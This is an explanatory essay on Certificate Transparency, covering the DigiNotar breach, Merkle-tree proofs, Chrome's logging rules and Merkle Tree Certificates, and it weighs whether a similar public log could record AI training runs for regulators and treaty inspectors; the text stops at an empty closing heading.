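# Certificate Transparency as a model for public logs of AI training runs

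## Certificates, training runs and what a log can leave out

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that record the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Google engineers Ben Laurie and Adam Langley proposed it in November 2011, a few months after an attacker broke into a Dutch company and produced hundreds of false certificates. A log's operator can add entries, but nobody can remove or alter one without detection. The logs are now nearly complete because the main browsers reject certificates without proof of logging, so a site with an unlogged certificate loses most of its visitors.

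AI training has no equivalent of Certificate Transparency. Developers can publish a model with any account of its training, or keep it to themselves, in which case it may leave no public trace. Following the web's method, model hubs, hosting companies, users' devices or regulators could refuse any model that lacks a logged record of its training. Whether this would produce a complete log depends on what a complete log must contain.

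### Certificates and the DigiNotar attack

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it has to check that the server belongs to the bank. Encryption alone does not prove this, because an impostor can also encrypt the connection. The site therefore presents a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a named website. An organisation called a certificate authority (CA) issues and signs the certificate. Each browser has a list of CAs it trusts and accepts a certificate if its signature traces back to one of them.

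Any CA on the list can vouch for any website. *Operation Black Tulip*, a note by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, on the 2011 attack, puts the number of trusted CAs at about 600 and concludes that the system is only as secure as the weakest of them. A bank that buys its certificate from a careful CA is still exposed if an attacker breaks into another CA.

DigiNotar was careless about security. In *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”*, Prins (2011) reported that his security firm, Fox-IT, found all the CA servers in one Windows domain, where a single weak password gave access to all of them. The first traces of the intruder dated from June 17. DigiNotar's daily check found 128 rogue certificates on July 19, and its staff found 129 more the next day and another 75 by July 27. They revoked these certificates without telling the public. But a certificate covering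 Google's addresses, which the attacker had made on July 10, stayed valid until the evening of August 29.

With a false certificate and control of part of the network, an eavesdropper can intercept traffic between a user and Google, read it and pass it on, while the browser shows a normal secure connection. Browsers often check with the issuing CA that a certificate is still valid, so DigiNotar's server recorded requests from victims' browsers. Prins counted requests about the Google certificate from around 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99 per cent of them in Iran. ENISA considers this figure only an indication, because some browsers don't make this check and an attacker can block or fake the requests.

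The serial number of the Google certificate did not appear in DigiNotar's records. Fox-IT identified 531 fraudulent certificates but could not rule out others, because the CA's own list was incomplete. DigiNotar's status server also normally returned "good" for serial numbers it had no record of, until it began returning "revoked" on September 1. Because nobody could list all the certificates to revoke, the only remedy, ENISA noted, was to remove DigiNotar's root certificate from every browser, which also disabled its legitimate certificates. The Dutch government had relied on DigiNotar, and *Certificate Transparency*, Laurie's 2014 account of the system, reports that as a result people in the Netherlands could not buy or sell cars and customs could not clear goods electronically. DigiNotar went bankrupt on September 20.

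The issuer's private records had been the only list, and the attacker could issue certificates without touching it. Laurie and Langley (2011), in *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability*, proposed a public list that the issuer could not bypass. Every publicly visible certificate would go into a log, and browsers would reject any that arrived without proof of this. Under their scheme a CA that issues a false certificate has poor options. If it leaves the certificate out of the log, browsers refuse it. If it logs the certificate, the real owner of the site can see the entry and have the certificate revoked. The remaining route is to find a log operator willing to hand out a false proof, and the fraud then comes to light when someone compares the proof with the published log. (In the version that browsers came to use, the proof is usually a receipt, a log's signed promise that it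 has published an entry or soon will.)

*RFC 6962*, the 2013 standard issued by the internet protocol body, the IETF, states that the logs let interested parties detect false certificates but do not prevent them. Detection needs a monitor, a party that reads the whole log looking for wrong or suspicious entries. It also needs a gatekeeper, which on the web is the browser, to refuse any item that comes without proof of logging. This requirement may be called an acceptance rule.

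### Training runs and weights

Applying this model to AI requires specifying what would be logged and at what point a gatekeeper might check it. A language model begins as a large set of numbers with random values. During a training run, software feeds the model text cut into tokens, which are pieces roughly the length of a short word. The software compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The final numbers, called weights, make up the model. According to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring training runs, the largest runs occupy hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

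A run of that size needs a building full of equipment, but the resulting weights are a file that, as Shavit points out, people can copy undetectably. Training is therefore much easier to control than the transfer of weights.

Models reach their users by two main routes. A developer can upload the weights to a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face or Kaggle where others can download and adapt them. Or a company can offer hosted access, keeping the weights on its own machines while customers send requests to the model. These customers never hold the weights, so the hosting company would have to check them against the log entry. An organisation can also train a model and use it only internally, which has no counterpart in web browsing.

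Publishers on model hubs usually release a model's weights with a document called a model card. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) observe that users must take the card at face value, since nothing stops a publisher from lying in it. They propose that publishers sign their models and record the signing in a public log based on Certificate Transparency. A user could then confirm that a downloaded file is the one the publisher meant to release and the same one everyone else received, but not how the publisher made it. That would require the log to include an attested training record, which is an entry that ties particular weights to a described training run and provides evidence for the description.

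### How large is a run?

Most proposals concern only large runs, and the usual measure of size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a dense model, meaning one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a standard estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The parameters are, near enough, the individual weights. The 6 comes from counting operations per parameter per token: one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, then about twice as much work to calculate how each weight should change. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

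6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Legislators have based legal duties on numbers like this. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover the EU's AI Act, under which a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk. The model's provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks, according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The 70-billion-parameter model in the example is below the threshold, but by the same formula it would cross it if trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

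The formula estimates compute well for the main training run but poorly for the work around it. The European Commission (2025) asks providers to count, as a general rule, all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the production of non-public synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Providers may estimate compute from the model's design, as the formula does, or from chip use, and the estimate must be accurate to within 30 per cent. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* includes a worked example of each method. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, the same as the formula gives. Another, with only 1 billion parameters, used 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and reached 6.5 × 10²³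 FLOP, almost nine times as much.

A small model can be the product of a large training run. Anyone who has the weights can count the parameters, but the file doesn't record how many tokens or chip hours the run used. Those figures have to come from the developer or from evidence gathered during the run.

### Three meanings of a trustworthy log

If a public log of training runs existed and some gatekeepers applied an acceptance rule, a reader might believe any of three things about the log.

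The weakest claim a public log can support is that its entries have not been altered. Cryptography can establish this, which is useful, but an empty log would also pass the test, so passing doesn't show that every training run was logged.

A stronger belief is that the log contains everything a gatekeeper accepts. The acceptance rule makes this true to the extent that gatekeepers enforce it, because developers must log an item before a gatekeeper will accept it.

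The strongest claim is that the log contains every training run that took place, whether or not anyone ever showed its model to a gatekeeper. If A stands for the runs behind accepted models, R for all runs and L for the runs in the log, a log is complete among accepted items when A ⊆ L and complete among all runs when R ⊆ L. Since A is part of R, a log that is complete among all runs is also complete among accepted items. But a log can be complete among accepted items and still omit runs whose models were never shown to a gatekeeper.

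Suppose developers carry out ten large training runs in a year, each producing one model. They release six of the models through hubs and hosting companies that apply the rule. The other four never reach a gatekeeper, perhaps because their developers keep them for internal use. The log then has six entries. All six may be accurate and unaltered, and the log includes every model that gatekeepers accepted. But the log could have been identical if developers had carried out only six runs that year, or sixty, so a monitor can't use it to determine how many runs took place.

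The web can tolerate unlogged certificates because a false certificate does its damage by getting a browser to accept it, and browsers that enforce the logging rule will reject one that isn't logged. For Laurie, there was arguably no point in logging certificates from CAs that browsers do not recognise, since browsers will refuse them anyway. Laurie and Langley let private CAs, the kind a company's administrators add to their own machines, opt out. Even the IETF standard, which describes logs of "all issued certificates", covers only public website certificates from public CAs. The designers aimed to log every certificate that browsers would accept, which was enough for their purpose.

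Unlike a certificate, a model can be used without passing any check. The organisation that trained it can have it write code, run experiments or look for security holes, so the four runs missing from the log may matter as much as the six in it.

### Who needs to know about every run

A customer choosing a model on a hub mostly cares about that model, but governments have reasons to ask about other runs too. Shavit lists reporting requirements for large runs among the rules that monitoring could support, so that regulators learn of new capabilities early. Like a reader of the log, a regulator cannot tell from the reports who failed to send one. How much this matters depends on the rule. The EU's duty, as the European Commission describes it, concerns models that a provider means to place on the market, so it does not require a record of every run. A rule meant to warn a government about whatever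 its companies are building would need that complete record.

The need for evidence that a training run did not happen is greatest between states. If two governments agree not to train a certain kind of model, each wants evidence that the other has complied, and a list of permitted runs does not provide it. Shavit proposes proving that a forbidden run did not happen partly by showing which runs did, and tying the chips to those runs. This works only if inspectors also know roughly how many chips there are.

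*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), turns this into a general scheme for compute use on the scale of thousands of high-end chips over several months. Inspectors must verify that declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. To check a declared use, they must confirm that the developer did the run it described and that the run was allowed. Undeclared uses can take place either in known data centres, concealed by the declared work, or in undisclosed ones.

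For example, a known data centre might have 20,000 chips, which provide two million chip-days over 100 days. If its owner declares training runs that account for 1.2 million of them, inspectors have to find out whether the other 800,000 were used to serve customers, left idle or used for an undeclared run. Even a perfect answer would cover only that data centre, so inspectors would have to search for hidden ones separately.

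In these terms, the six logged runs are declared uses, and an attested training record could help show that the declarations are true. The other four are undeclared in the public log, though their developers might still have reported them to a government in confidence, which is the sort of declaration Baker and colleagues have in mind. The acceptance rule does very little to help find these four. Looking at public products has the same limit, according to the paper, because it misses large non-public deployments, such as disinformation operations or unsafe uses in research.

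This is a serious gap for a treaty, because a party that wants to cheat will choose the route inspectors are least likely to catch. Baker and colleagues therefore put a regime's overall chance of detecting a violation at roughly that of its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 10 per cent of undeclared runs, the overall chance is about 10 per cent, and better training records would not raise it. The remedies they suggest are security features on chips, devices that monitor data centres, whistleblowers and intelligence work, all of which lie outside the log. Many of the technical remedies do not yet exist in tested form.

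Baker and colleagues say inspectors could skip or simplify parts of the scheme when they want to confirm only a positive statement about how someone used large-scale compute. "This model came from that run" is one such statement, and a gatekeeper could ask for evidence of it without knowing anything about the developer's other runs.

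## How a certificate is logged and how a browser checks it

A certificate normally enters the public logs before the website that ordered it receives a copy, and it contains the logs' receipts. A browser can therefore decide whether to accept it without contacting a log.

### From request to receipt

Suppose a bank wants a 90-day certificate for www.bank.example. It sends a public key to a CA, which checks that the bank controls the address, for instance by having it place a particular file on the server. Browsers also require receipts from logs, and the most convenient place for these is inside the certificate. But the CA has to submit the certificate's contents to a log to get a receipt, and adding the receipt to a certificate it has already signed would invalidate the signature.

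The IETF's 2013 standard avoids this problem with a precertificate, a signed document with the same contents as the planned certificate (the site's name, its public key and the dates of validity) plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The standard treats the CA's signature on it as a binding intention to issue the certificate, so a CA that signs a false precertificate can't excuse itself by saying that the final version never existed.

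The CA sends the precertificate to two or more logs. Each log checks that the signature traces back to a CA on its list, which keeps out junk and ensures that every entry has an accountable issuer. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* also lets a log reject expired or revoked certificates, and it requires a new log to accept only certificates that expire within a set range of dates, which controls the log's growth. If a log accepts a submission, it returns a receipt containing the log's identifier, the time, and a signature over the time and the certificate's contents. It must not issue a receipt for a submission it rejects.

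The CA then removes the marker, inserts the receipts, signs the result and sends it to the bank. A server can also send receipts separately while it sets up a connection, but most server software does not support this, so CAs usually embed them.

### What Chrome checks

When a customer connects, the bank's server sends the certificate. Chrome first checks, as usual, that the signature leads back to a trusted CA, and if that fails it ignores the receipts. If the check succeeds, Chrome removes the receipts from the certificate to recover the contents that the logs signed. It then verifies each log's signature with that log's public key, taken from a list that Google supplies.

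The exact rule is in Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*. It depends on the status that Google gives each log. A log is in good standing if its status is "qualified", "usable" or "read-only". Once Google retires a log, only the receipts it issued before that date count. For embedded receipts, Chrome requires all of the following:

- receipts from at least two distinct logs if the certificate's lifetime is 180 days or less, and from at least three if it is longer;
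- among those receipts, at least two from logs with different operators;
- at least one receipt from a log that is in good standing at the time of the check.

In the examples below, companies A and B each operate logs, and any retired log issued its receipt before it retired.

| Certificate lifetime | Embedded receipts | Result in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | one log from A, one from B, both in good standing | accepted |
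| 90 days | two logs from A | refused: only one operator |
| 90 days | one log from A in good standing, one retired log from B | accepted |
| 90 days | one log from A, one from B, both retired | refused: no log in good standing |
| 190 days | one log from A, one from B, both in good standing | refused: only two logs |
| 190 days | two logs from A, one from B, all in good standing | accepted |

The allowance for retired logs lets Google drop a badly run log without disabling every website whose certificate has a receipt from it. The allowance doesn't cover receipts that the server sends separately. At least two of those must come from logs in good standing, again with different operators, whatever the certificate's lifetime.

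Chrome's rules allow a CA to issue a certificate without receipts, but any version of Chrome that enforces the Certificate Transparency policy will reject that certificate, apart from rare exceptions that company administrators can set.

Google publishes a new list of logs every day, and a copy of Chrome that has gone 70 days without a fresh list stops requiring receipts. Without this limit, an old browser would reject good certificates whose receipts came from logs missing from its list. But the limit also means that an attacker who can keep a device from updating for that long can then use an unlogged certificate against it.

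### Four entries in a Merkle tree

A signature on a receipt shows who issued it. The system uses a Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes, to show that an entry is in the log and that the operator has not changed the log since. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, 32 bytes long in these logs. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one.

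Take a log with four entries, numbered 0 to 3. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, called the root:

```
              root = H(h01, h23)
             /                  \
    h01 = H(h0, h1)       h23 = H(h2, h3)
      /       \             /       \
    h0         h1         h2         h3
    |          |          |          |
 entry 0    entry 1    entry 2    entry 3
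```

H(a, b) means the hash of a and b joined. The standard puts one extra byte in front of entries and a different one in front of pairs, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. This signature covers the whole log, because a change to any entry would change the root.

Suppose the bank's certificate is entry 2 and someone wants to confirm that it is in the log. The operator sends an inclusion proof, here the hashes h3 and h01. The checker computes h2 from the certificate, combines it with h3 to get h23, combines h01 with h23 to get a root, and compares this with the signed root. If they match, the certificate is in the tree. To fake a match for a missing certificate, the operator would have to find hashes that combine into the signed root, which is as hard as finding two files with the same fingerprint.

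The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, and each doubling of the log adds one level. Thirty doublings give

2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 entries,

so a log of about a billion entries needs a proof of some 30 hashes, or 30 × 32 = 960 bytes. Sending the hashes of all the entries would take about 32 gigabytes. The size of the entries makes no difference to the length of the proof. An entry could stand for a certificate of a few kilobytes or for a model with 70 billion parameters, which fills 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

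A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log contains everything in an earlier one, in the same order. Suppose the log had three entries on Monday and four on Tuesday. On Monday entry 2 had no partner, so the root was H(h01, h2). On Tuesday entry 3 was paired with it, so the root became H(h01, H(h2, h3)). The operator sends h01, h2 and h3, and the checker rebuilds Monday's root from h01 and h2, then Tuesday's from all three. If the operator had replaced entry 1 overnight, h01 would have changed, and no single value of h01 would produce both signed roots. For large logs this proof is about as short as an inclusion proof, so a monitor can confirm that the operator has only added entries without downloading the whole log again. The monitor still has to read the new entries to find false certificates.

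### Why a receipt is only a promise

The bank's certificate contains neither kind of proof. So that CAs don't have to wait, a log may issue a receipt before it has added the entry to its tree, when no inclusion proof yet exists. Each log has a stated maximum delay between issuing the receipt and adding the entry. This has usually been 24 hours for logs of the original design, while Google sets a maximum of one minute for a newer type. Stark and Thompson (2020), two Chrome engineers, point out in their design document *Opt-in SCT Auditing* that Chrome was checking the signatures on receipts without checking whether the logs had published the certificates.

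An attacker who controls a CA, as DigiNotar's attacker did, might want a false certificate for the bank that the bank will never find. The attacker would need receipts from logs run by two different operators, and both operators would have to keep the entry out of the trees they publish. If only one cooperates, a monitor can find the certificate in the other's log. A longer-lived certificate needs a third receipt, but the same operator can run two of the three logs.

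An attacker who stole a signing key from each operator could produce the receipts without the operators' knowledge. A retired log's key would also be useful, because the attacker could backdate a receipt to before the retirement. Chrome would still require a receipt from another operator's log in good standing.

The safety of the two-operator rule depends on how separate the operators are. Google requires each new operator to declare that it is organisationally independent of the others and to report any change. If true, the declaration rules out common ownership, but two independent companies in the same country can still receive the same secret court order.

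Besides leaving an entry out, a dishonest operator can keep two trees, one with the false certificate and one without, and sign the roots of both. It shows the first to the victim and the second to everyone else. This is called a split view, and it defeats even a browser that demands an inclusion proof, because the proof is valid for the tree the victim sees. The signed roots are evidence of the split, but only to someone who sees both. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries show that the operator cheated, and if the trees differ in size, the operator can't produce a consistency proof between them.

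### Auditing receipts without exposing browsing history

A browser could audit a receipt most simply by asking the log for an inclusion proof, but the log's operator would learn from a request about www.bank.example that the user visits that bank. Thousands of such requests would give the operator a browsing history. Stark and Thompson considered this loss of privacy unacceptable.

In their design, Chrome sends Google a sample of receipts and certificates, taken only from users who have already agreed to share extra security data. Google compares the receipts with its own records of what the logs contain and raises an alert if a promised entry is missing. Chrome decides at random whether to report a certificate the first time it encounters one, and keeps that decision while the certificate stays in its cache. At a sampling rate of one in ten, Chrome would report an average of ten certificates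 for a user who visits 100 sites.

This works much better against broad attacks than narrow ones. If a fraction f of users have opted in and Chrome reports a fraction s of their certificates, the chance that at least one of n victims reports the false certificate is

1 − (1 − f × s)ⁿ.

If f is 5 per cent and s is 10 per cent, which are invented but plausible values, an attack on ten people has about a 5 per cent chance of producing a report, and an attack on a thousand people has a chance of over 99 per cent. An attack on the scale of DigiNotar's would almost certainly produce a report, while an attack on a single dissident would probably go unnoticed.

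A careful attacker can lower the odds of detection. Stark and Thompson note that someone watching the network could work out which users have opted in and avoid attacking them, or could block the reports for as long as the victim stays on a network the attacker controls. The first version of the system did not retry failed reports. The engineers expected that a determined or lucky attacker could probably always evade auditing, but would have to keep up the interception for longer and tailor it to Chrome. Auditing also catches logs that lose entries by accident.

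This design protects privacy only through consent and sampling, and Google still learns about some of the volunteers' visits. Stark and Thompson hoped to develop a method that did not need volunteers. In one general technique, the browser sends only the first few bits of a certificate's fingerprint, receives every entry that begins with them, and looks for the exact match itself. In a collection of a billion certificates, about 950 match a given 20-bit prefix, so the server's operator learns only that the user saw one of those.

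Monitors can compare their views of a log without sharing browsing data, because they only need to exchange signed roots. A signed root is a fingerprint of the whole log, and an honest operator gives everyone the same one. Google tests logs before and after admitting them to Chrome. It submits its own certificates to see whether they appear in time, and checks that each log only grows and is "consistent from every point of view". It can remove a log from Chrome at any time.

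The two checks complement each other. Comparing roots can show that Google and other monitors see the same tree, but it cannot reveal a receipt for an entry that is in nobody's tree. Auditing compares the receipts users received with the tree that monitors see, so it can expose an omitted entry or a split view in which the victim's tree is hidden from Google. However, users must still rely on Google to recognise and report the misconduct. A public log of training records would need similar arrangements if hubs accepted receipts. A hub could instead ask for inclusion proofs directly, because it has no browsing history to protect and the models it hosts are public.

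### Merkle Tree Certificates

Engineers at Google, Apple, Cloudflare and the software firm Geomys are now designing a certificate that contains the inclusion proof itself. Their main reason is that quantum computers may one day break the signatures that certificates use, and the replacements are much larger. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien et al., 2026), a draft IETF standard, compares today's 64-byte signatures with 2,420 bytes for one post-quantum scheme and 3,309 for a stronger version. A certificate with two receipts needs at least three signatures, one from the CA and one from each log. Three signatures add 192 bytes to every new connection now, and would add 7,260 or 9,927 bytes with the new schemes. The logs would grow too, because they store the CA's signature and the site's key with each entry.

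At present, a CA signs a certificate or precertificate and then sends it to logs that other organisations run. The draft reverses this order. With a Merkle Tree Certificate (MTC), the CA checks the bank's request, adds an entry to its own log, and signs the state of the log, which certifies every entry in it. Other organisations, called cosigners, check that the log has only grown and add their signatures. Some cosigners, called mirrors, also keep a copy of the log for monitors to read. The certificate consists of the bank's details, an inclusion proof, and the signatures on the part of the tree that contains the entry. The CA cannot make a valid certificate without a log entry, because the proof that the entry is in the tree replaces a separate signature on the certificate.

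A smaller version of the certificate has no signatures. From time to time the CA's log reaches a "landmark" size. The update service checks the signatures, and browsers then download the corresponding hashes in the background. Suppose the CA logs the bank's entry at 10:20 and the next landmark comes at 11:00. Until a browser has the 11:00 hashes, the bank sends it the full certificate. After that, the inclusion proof is enough. In both versions the proof arrives with the certificate, so the browser can confirm the entry is in the tree without telling anyone which site the user is visiting.

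In a trial with Chrome, Cloudflare tested the smaller version on 1,000 domains. Half the installations of Chrome Beta from version 146 onwards took part. In the presentation *MTC experiment early results*, Cloudflare engineer Valenta reports that the largest proof was 512 bytes, or 16 hashes, and expects 700 to 800 bytes at the scale of the whole web. Landmarks came every hour, and each browser had to store only about 10 kilobytes of them. Each MTC in the trial was backed by an ordinary certificate, so the experiment tested speed and feasibility rather than whether the new system could be trusted alone.

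MTCs replace the promise with a proof, but the proof applies to a particular tree, and a CA could still build a private tree for a victim. Requiring cosigners makes this harder, because an attacker would need the CA and enough cosigners to sign a tree that monitors never see. The number and independence of the cosigners therefore matter as much as those of log operators do today. Google's *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* requires mirrors' signatures on full certificates even during testing, and asks participants to run a mirror. Apple's rules require three cosignatures and a validity of seven days, according to Ivezic (2026) in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*.

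The draft also lets CAs and mirrors delete entries that expired long ago. The loss is small for certificates, since browsers no longer accept expired ones. A training record has no natural expiry date, because people can keep using a model's weights as long as they have a copy.

At the end of 2026, MTCs were close to release but not yet in general use. The Hacker News' *Google Develops Merkle Tree Certificates to Enable Quantum-Resistant HTTPS in Chrome* (2026) reported that in March Google planned to begin issuing public MTCs in the first quarter of 2027, with the help of established log operators, and to settle the terms for other CAs in the third quarter. Chrome had no immediate plan to accept post-quantum certificates of the traditional kind. Cloudflare, which is setting up its own CA, also aimed to issue MTCs in the first quarter of 2027. Its applications to the Chrome, Apple, Microsoft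 and Mozilla root programs, which decide which CAs their software trusts, were all pending at the end of September, according to Help Net Security's *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (2026).

The pace then increased after the US National Security Agency advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, citing recent discoveries that affect some current systems. Let's Encrypt, a CA that issues free certificates, brought its plans forward and hopes to offer MTCs to all its users in early February 2027, though Root.cz's *Let’s Encrypt chce zpřístupnit postkvantové certifikáty už v únoru* adds that the date depends partly on browser makers and root programs. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) promised availability "very early next year" and said that organisations had begun testing their software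 with each other's and that most other major browsers had announced support. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* also backs MTCs, but notes that no publicly trusted post-quantum CA exists yet. The public web will continue to rely on receipts until one does.

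## How browsers phased in rejection and how complete logging became

Chrome began requiring receipts for all new certificates in 2018, five years after the IETF published the standard. Google had first tried the rule on smaller groups of certificates, and the first penalty was only the loss of a label in the address bar. Apple adopted the rule later in 2018, and Mozilla adopted it in 2025.

| Start | Certificates covered | Result without enough receipts |
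|---|---|---|
| 2013 | none (logging is voluntary) | no effect |
| early 2015 | extended-validation certificates | Chrome hides the company's name but loads the site |
| autumn 2016 | Symantec certificates issued after 1 June 2016 | Chrome refuses the connection |
| July 2018 | all public certificates issued after 30 April 2018 | Chrome refuses the connection |
| October 2018 | newly issued public certificates | Apple's software refuses the connection |
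| February 2025 | certificates from CAs in Mozilla's root program | Firefox on desktop refuses the connection |
| November 2025 | the same | Firefox on Android refuses the connection |

### From voluntary logging to refusal

Few CAs logged their certificates while logging was optional. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (Scheitle, Gasser et al., 2018) reports that the early entries were mainly certificates from Google and GoDaddy. CAs and their customers had reasons not to log certificates, including commercial secrecy and security. A public entry reveals the names of a company's servers, and a name beginning with "cpanel" points to a management page where an attacker could try passwords.

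Chrome's first rule covered extended-validation (EV) certificates, for which the CA also checks a company's legal identity. Chrome used to display the company's name beside the address of a site with such a certificate. In September 2013 Google announced that Chrome would soon show the name only for certificates that complied with its logging policy. *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, 2019) found that most CAs waited until the month before the January 2015 deadline to start embedding receipts. Six of the eight authors worked at Google, so the study is largely the company's assessment of its own rollout, but few outsiders could have obtained the same data.

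Google shipped Chrome with a list of EV certificates that were already in the logs on 1 January 2015, so that their owners would not have to replace them. At first this list preserved the company name on more than 70 per cent of EV connections. A year later it did so on about 7 per cent, and Google dropped the list in June 2017. Chrome never hid the name on more than 4 per cent of EV connections. Some CAs still ignored the rule. Verizon Cybertrust, for example, issued 8,556 EV certificates between January 2015 and July 2018 and embedded receipts in six.

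In autumn 2016 Chrome began to refuse connections over logging failures, starting with sites that used new certificates from Symantec, a large CA that had issued certificates it should not have. Several popular websites stopped working. Symantec had let customers strip full domain names from the certificate copies it sent to the logs, an option intended for private internal names. Some large public sites had selected it by accident, and Chrome rejected the resulting receipts. In the week ending 9 September, logging failures made up 1.2 per cent of all certificate errors in Chrome. By mid-October the sites had mostly fixed the problem and the figure was 0.3 per cent.

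Google announced in October 2016 that the rule would cover all new certificates from October 2017. Scheitle and colleagues, who collected the contents of the logs, found that most CAs still did little to prepare. In April 2017 Google postponed the date to April 2018, and this time the CAs prepared. The five largest, which issued 99 per cent of certificates in April 2018, sharply increased their logging from March. Let's Encrypt went from logging no precertificates to more than two million a day.

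Chrome began enforcing the general rule in late July 2018, but only for certificates issued after 30 April. The cut-off exempted older certificates but weakened security somewhat, because a dishonest CA could have avoided the rule by backdating a certificate. That loophole closed as certificates dated before the cut-off expired.

Firefox took much longer. It had experimental code for checking receipts, but the code slowed connections down, and Mozilla's developers doubted that the security gain justified the work. *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (Keeler, 2025) announced enforcement from version 135, though a later Mozilla newsletter gives the version as 136. Keeler agreed with much of the criticism that the design is complicated for the fairly weak security it provides in practice, but still considered it useful. Site owners had little to do by then,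 since a site that worked in Chrome and Safari would normally work in Firefox too. Enforcement reached Android with version 145, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4*.

Firefox's arrival added less independence than a second browser could have, because Google's decisions normally settle which logs count in both browsers. Wilson (2025), in *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*, explains that Firefox recognises the logs on Google's list and that operators who want to join should apply to Google. Mozilla still reserves the right to reject a log.

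### What refusal did to websites and users

Stark and colleagues drew most of their figures from Chrome's usage statistics. Chrome had more than two billion installations, and from October 2016 it collected these statistics unless users opted out. The statistics included counts of receipts, connections and warnings but not the names of websites, so the team got names from error reports that users had agreed to send. They also used the records of Google's web crawler to examine three lists of websites, read the contents of 36 logs, and classified 75 discussions about logging errors on Chrome's help forum.

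In the week ending 1 February 2018, before the general rule took effect, Chrome required receipts, or made the EV label depend on them, for 15 per cent of encrypted connections, but 63.2 per cent of connections already met its policy. Adoption had grown quickly in 2015 and 2016, levelled off in 2017, and started to rise again as the 2018 deadline approached.

Much of the voluntary logging came from Cloudflare, which delivers traffic for many websites and logged every certificate it served. Among the 10,000 most popular sites, 42.4 per cent of the certificates that met the policy were ones Cloudflare had obtained for its customers. Another 26.8 per cent were Symantec certificates and 13.4 per cent were EV certificates, with some overlap. Of the popular sites that offered encryption, 54 per cent complied, compared with 36 per cent on a list of 1.9 million sites.

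The general rule caused few failures. In the week ending 2 September 2018 Chrome required receipts on 42.6 per cent of connections, and 99.5 per cent of these passed. The share of all connections that Chrome blocked was therefore about

0.426 × 0.005 ≈ 0.002,

or two in a thousand. Some of those would have loaded only an image or a tracking pixel, which a user might not miss.

Logging failures rose from 0.02 per cent of full-page certificate errors in February to 3.4 per cent in September. Users' error reports covered 119 sites in one week in early July and 9,649 in one week in September. The ten sites that caused the most errors in September had no receipts, and eight belonged to governments.

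Many users ignored the warnings. In the September week they clicked through 49 per cent of logging errors, compared with 28.2 per cent of all certificate errors that Chrome let them bypass. For warnings about phishing and malware, the figure in July was 4.9 per cent. Stark and colleagues could not say why people trusted the logging warning so little. A refusal that users can override gives only partial protection, and it is less effective if false alarms are common.

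Users could also get around the rule by switching browsers. In 14 of the 75 help forum discussions, people had tried another browser or said they would stop using Chrome for some or all sites. These users were a small group who chose to complain, and many had run into a bug in old copies of Chrome rather than an unlogged certificate. Still, the first gatekeeper to enforce a logging rule risks losing users to competitors that don't. A victim of an actual attack could also switch to a browser that accepts the false certificate.

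Stark and colleagues give three reasons for the smooth rollout. One is that a small number of CAs could do the work for all their customers. They contrast this with public key pinning, an earlier defence in which each website told browsers which keys to accept. Site owners found pinning hard to set up correctly, few adopted it, and Chrome decided to drop it. Another reason is the staged enforcement, which exposed faults such as Symantec's while they affected only a limited group of sites.

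The third is that browsers could set the details of their own policies, including how to treat a log that fails. In February 2017 a log run by the security company Venafi published two inconsistent versions of its contents after an outage at Amazon's cloud service. Google disqualified the log from that point on but left older receipts valid if the certificate also had receipts from sound logs. Google estimated that the decision affected fewer than 2,000 certificates.

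These reasons are plausible, but one success and one failure are weak evidence for general rules about such systems. According to the same study, logging would probably not have spread without Google and Cloudflare. Google controlled a popular browser, and many CAs acted only when that browser was about to penalise their customers. A log of training runs would share the first advantage, because few developers can afford very large runs, but it would also need a gatekeeper with comparable power over those developers.

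Certificates could still fail in large numbers after the rollout. In March 2023 the operator Sectigo moved one of its logs to new software and accidentally gave it a test log's signing key. For 20 hours the log issued receipts with the wrong signature. SSLMate's *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED (March 2023 Edition)* (2023) found that 12 CAs had put such receipts into certificates without checking them. Chrome, Safari and Edge rejected more than 150,000 certificates as a result.

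The precertificates for these were in a public log, but browsers check only the receipts, so they were refusing certificates that the CAs had logged. Sites hosted by Cloudflare kept working, even with certificates from one of the 12 CAs, because Cloudflare checks each certificate and gets extra receipts if needed.

### How many certificates are missing

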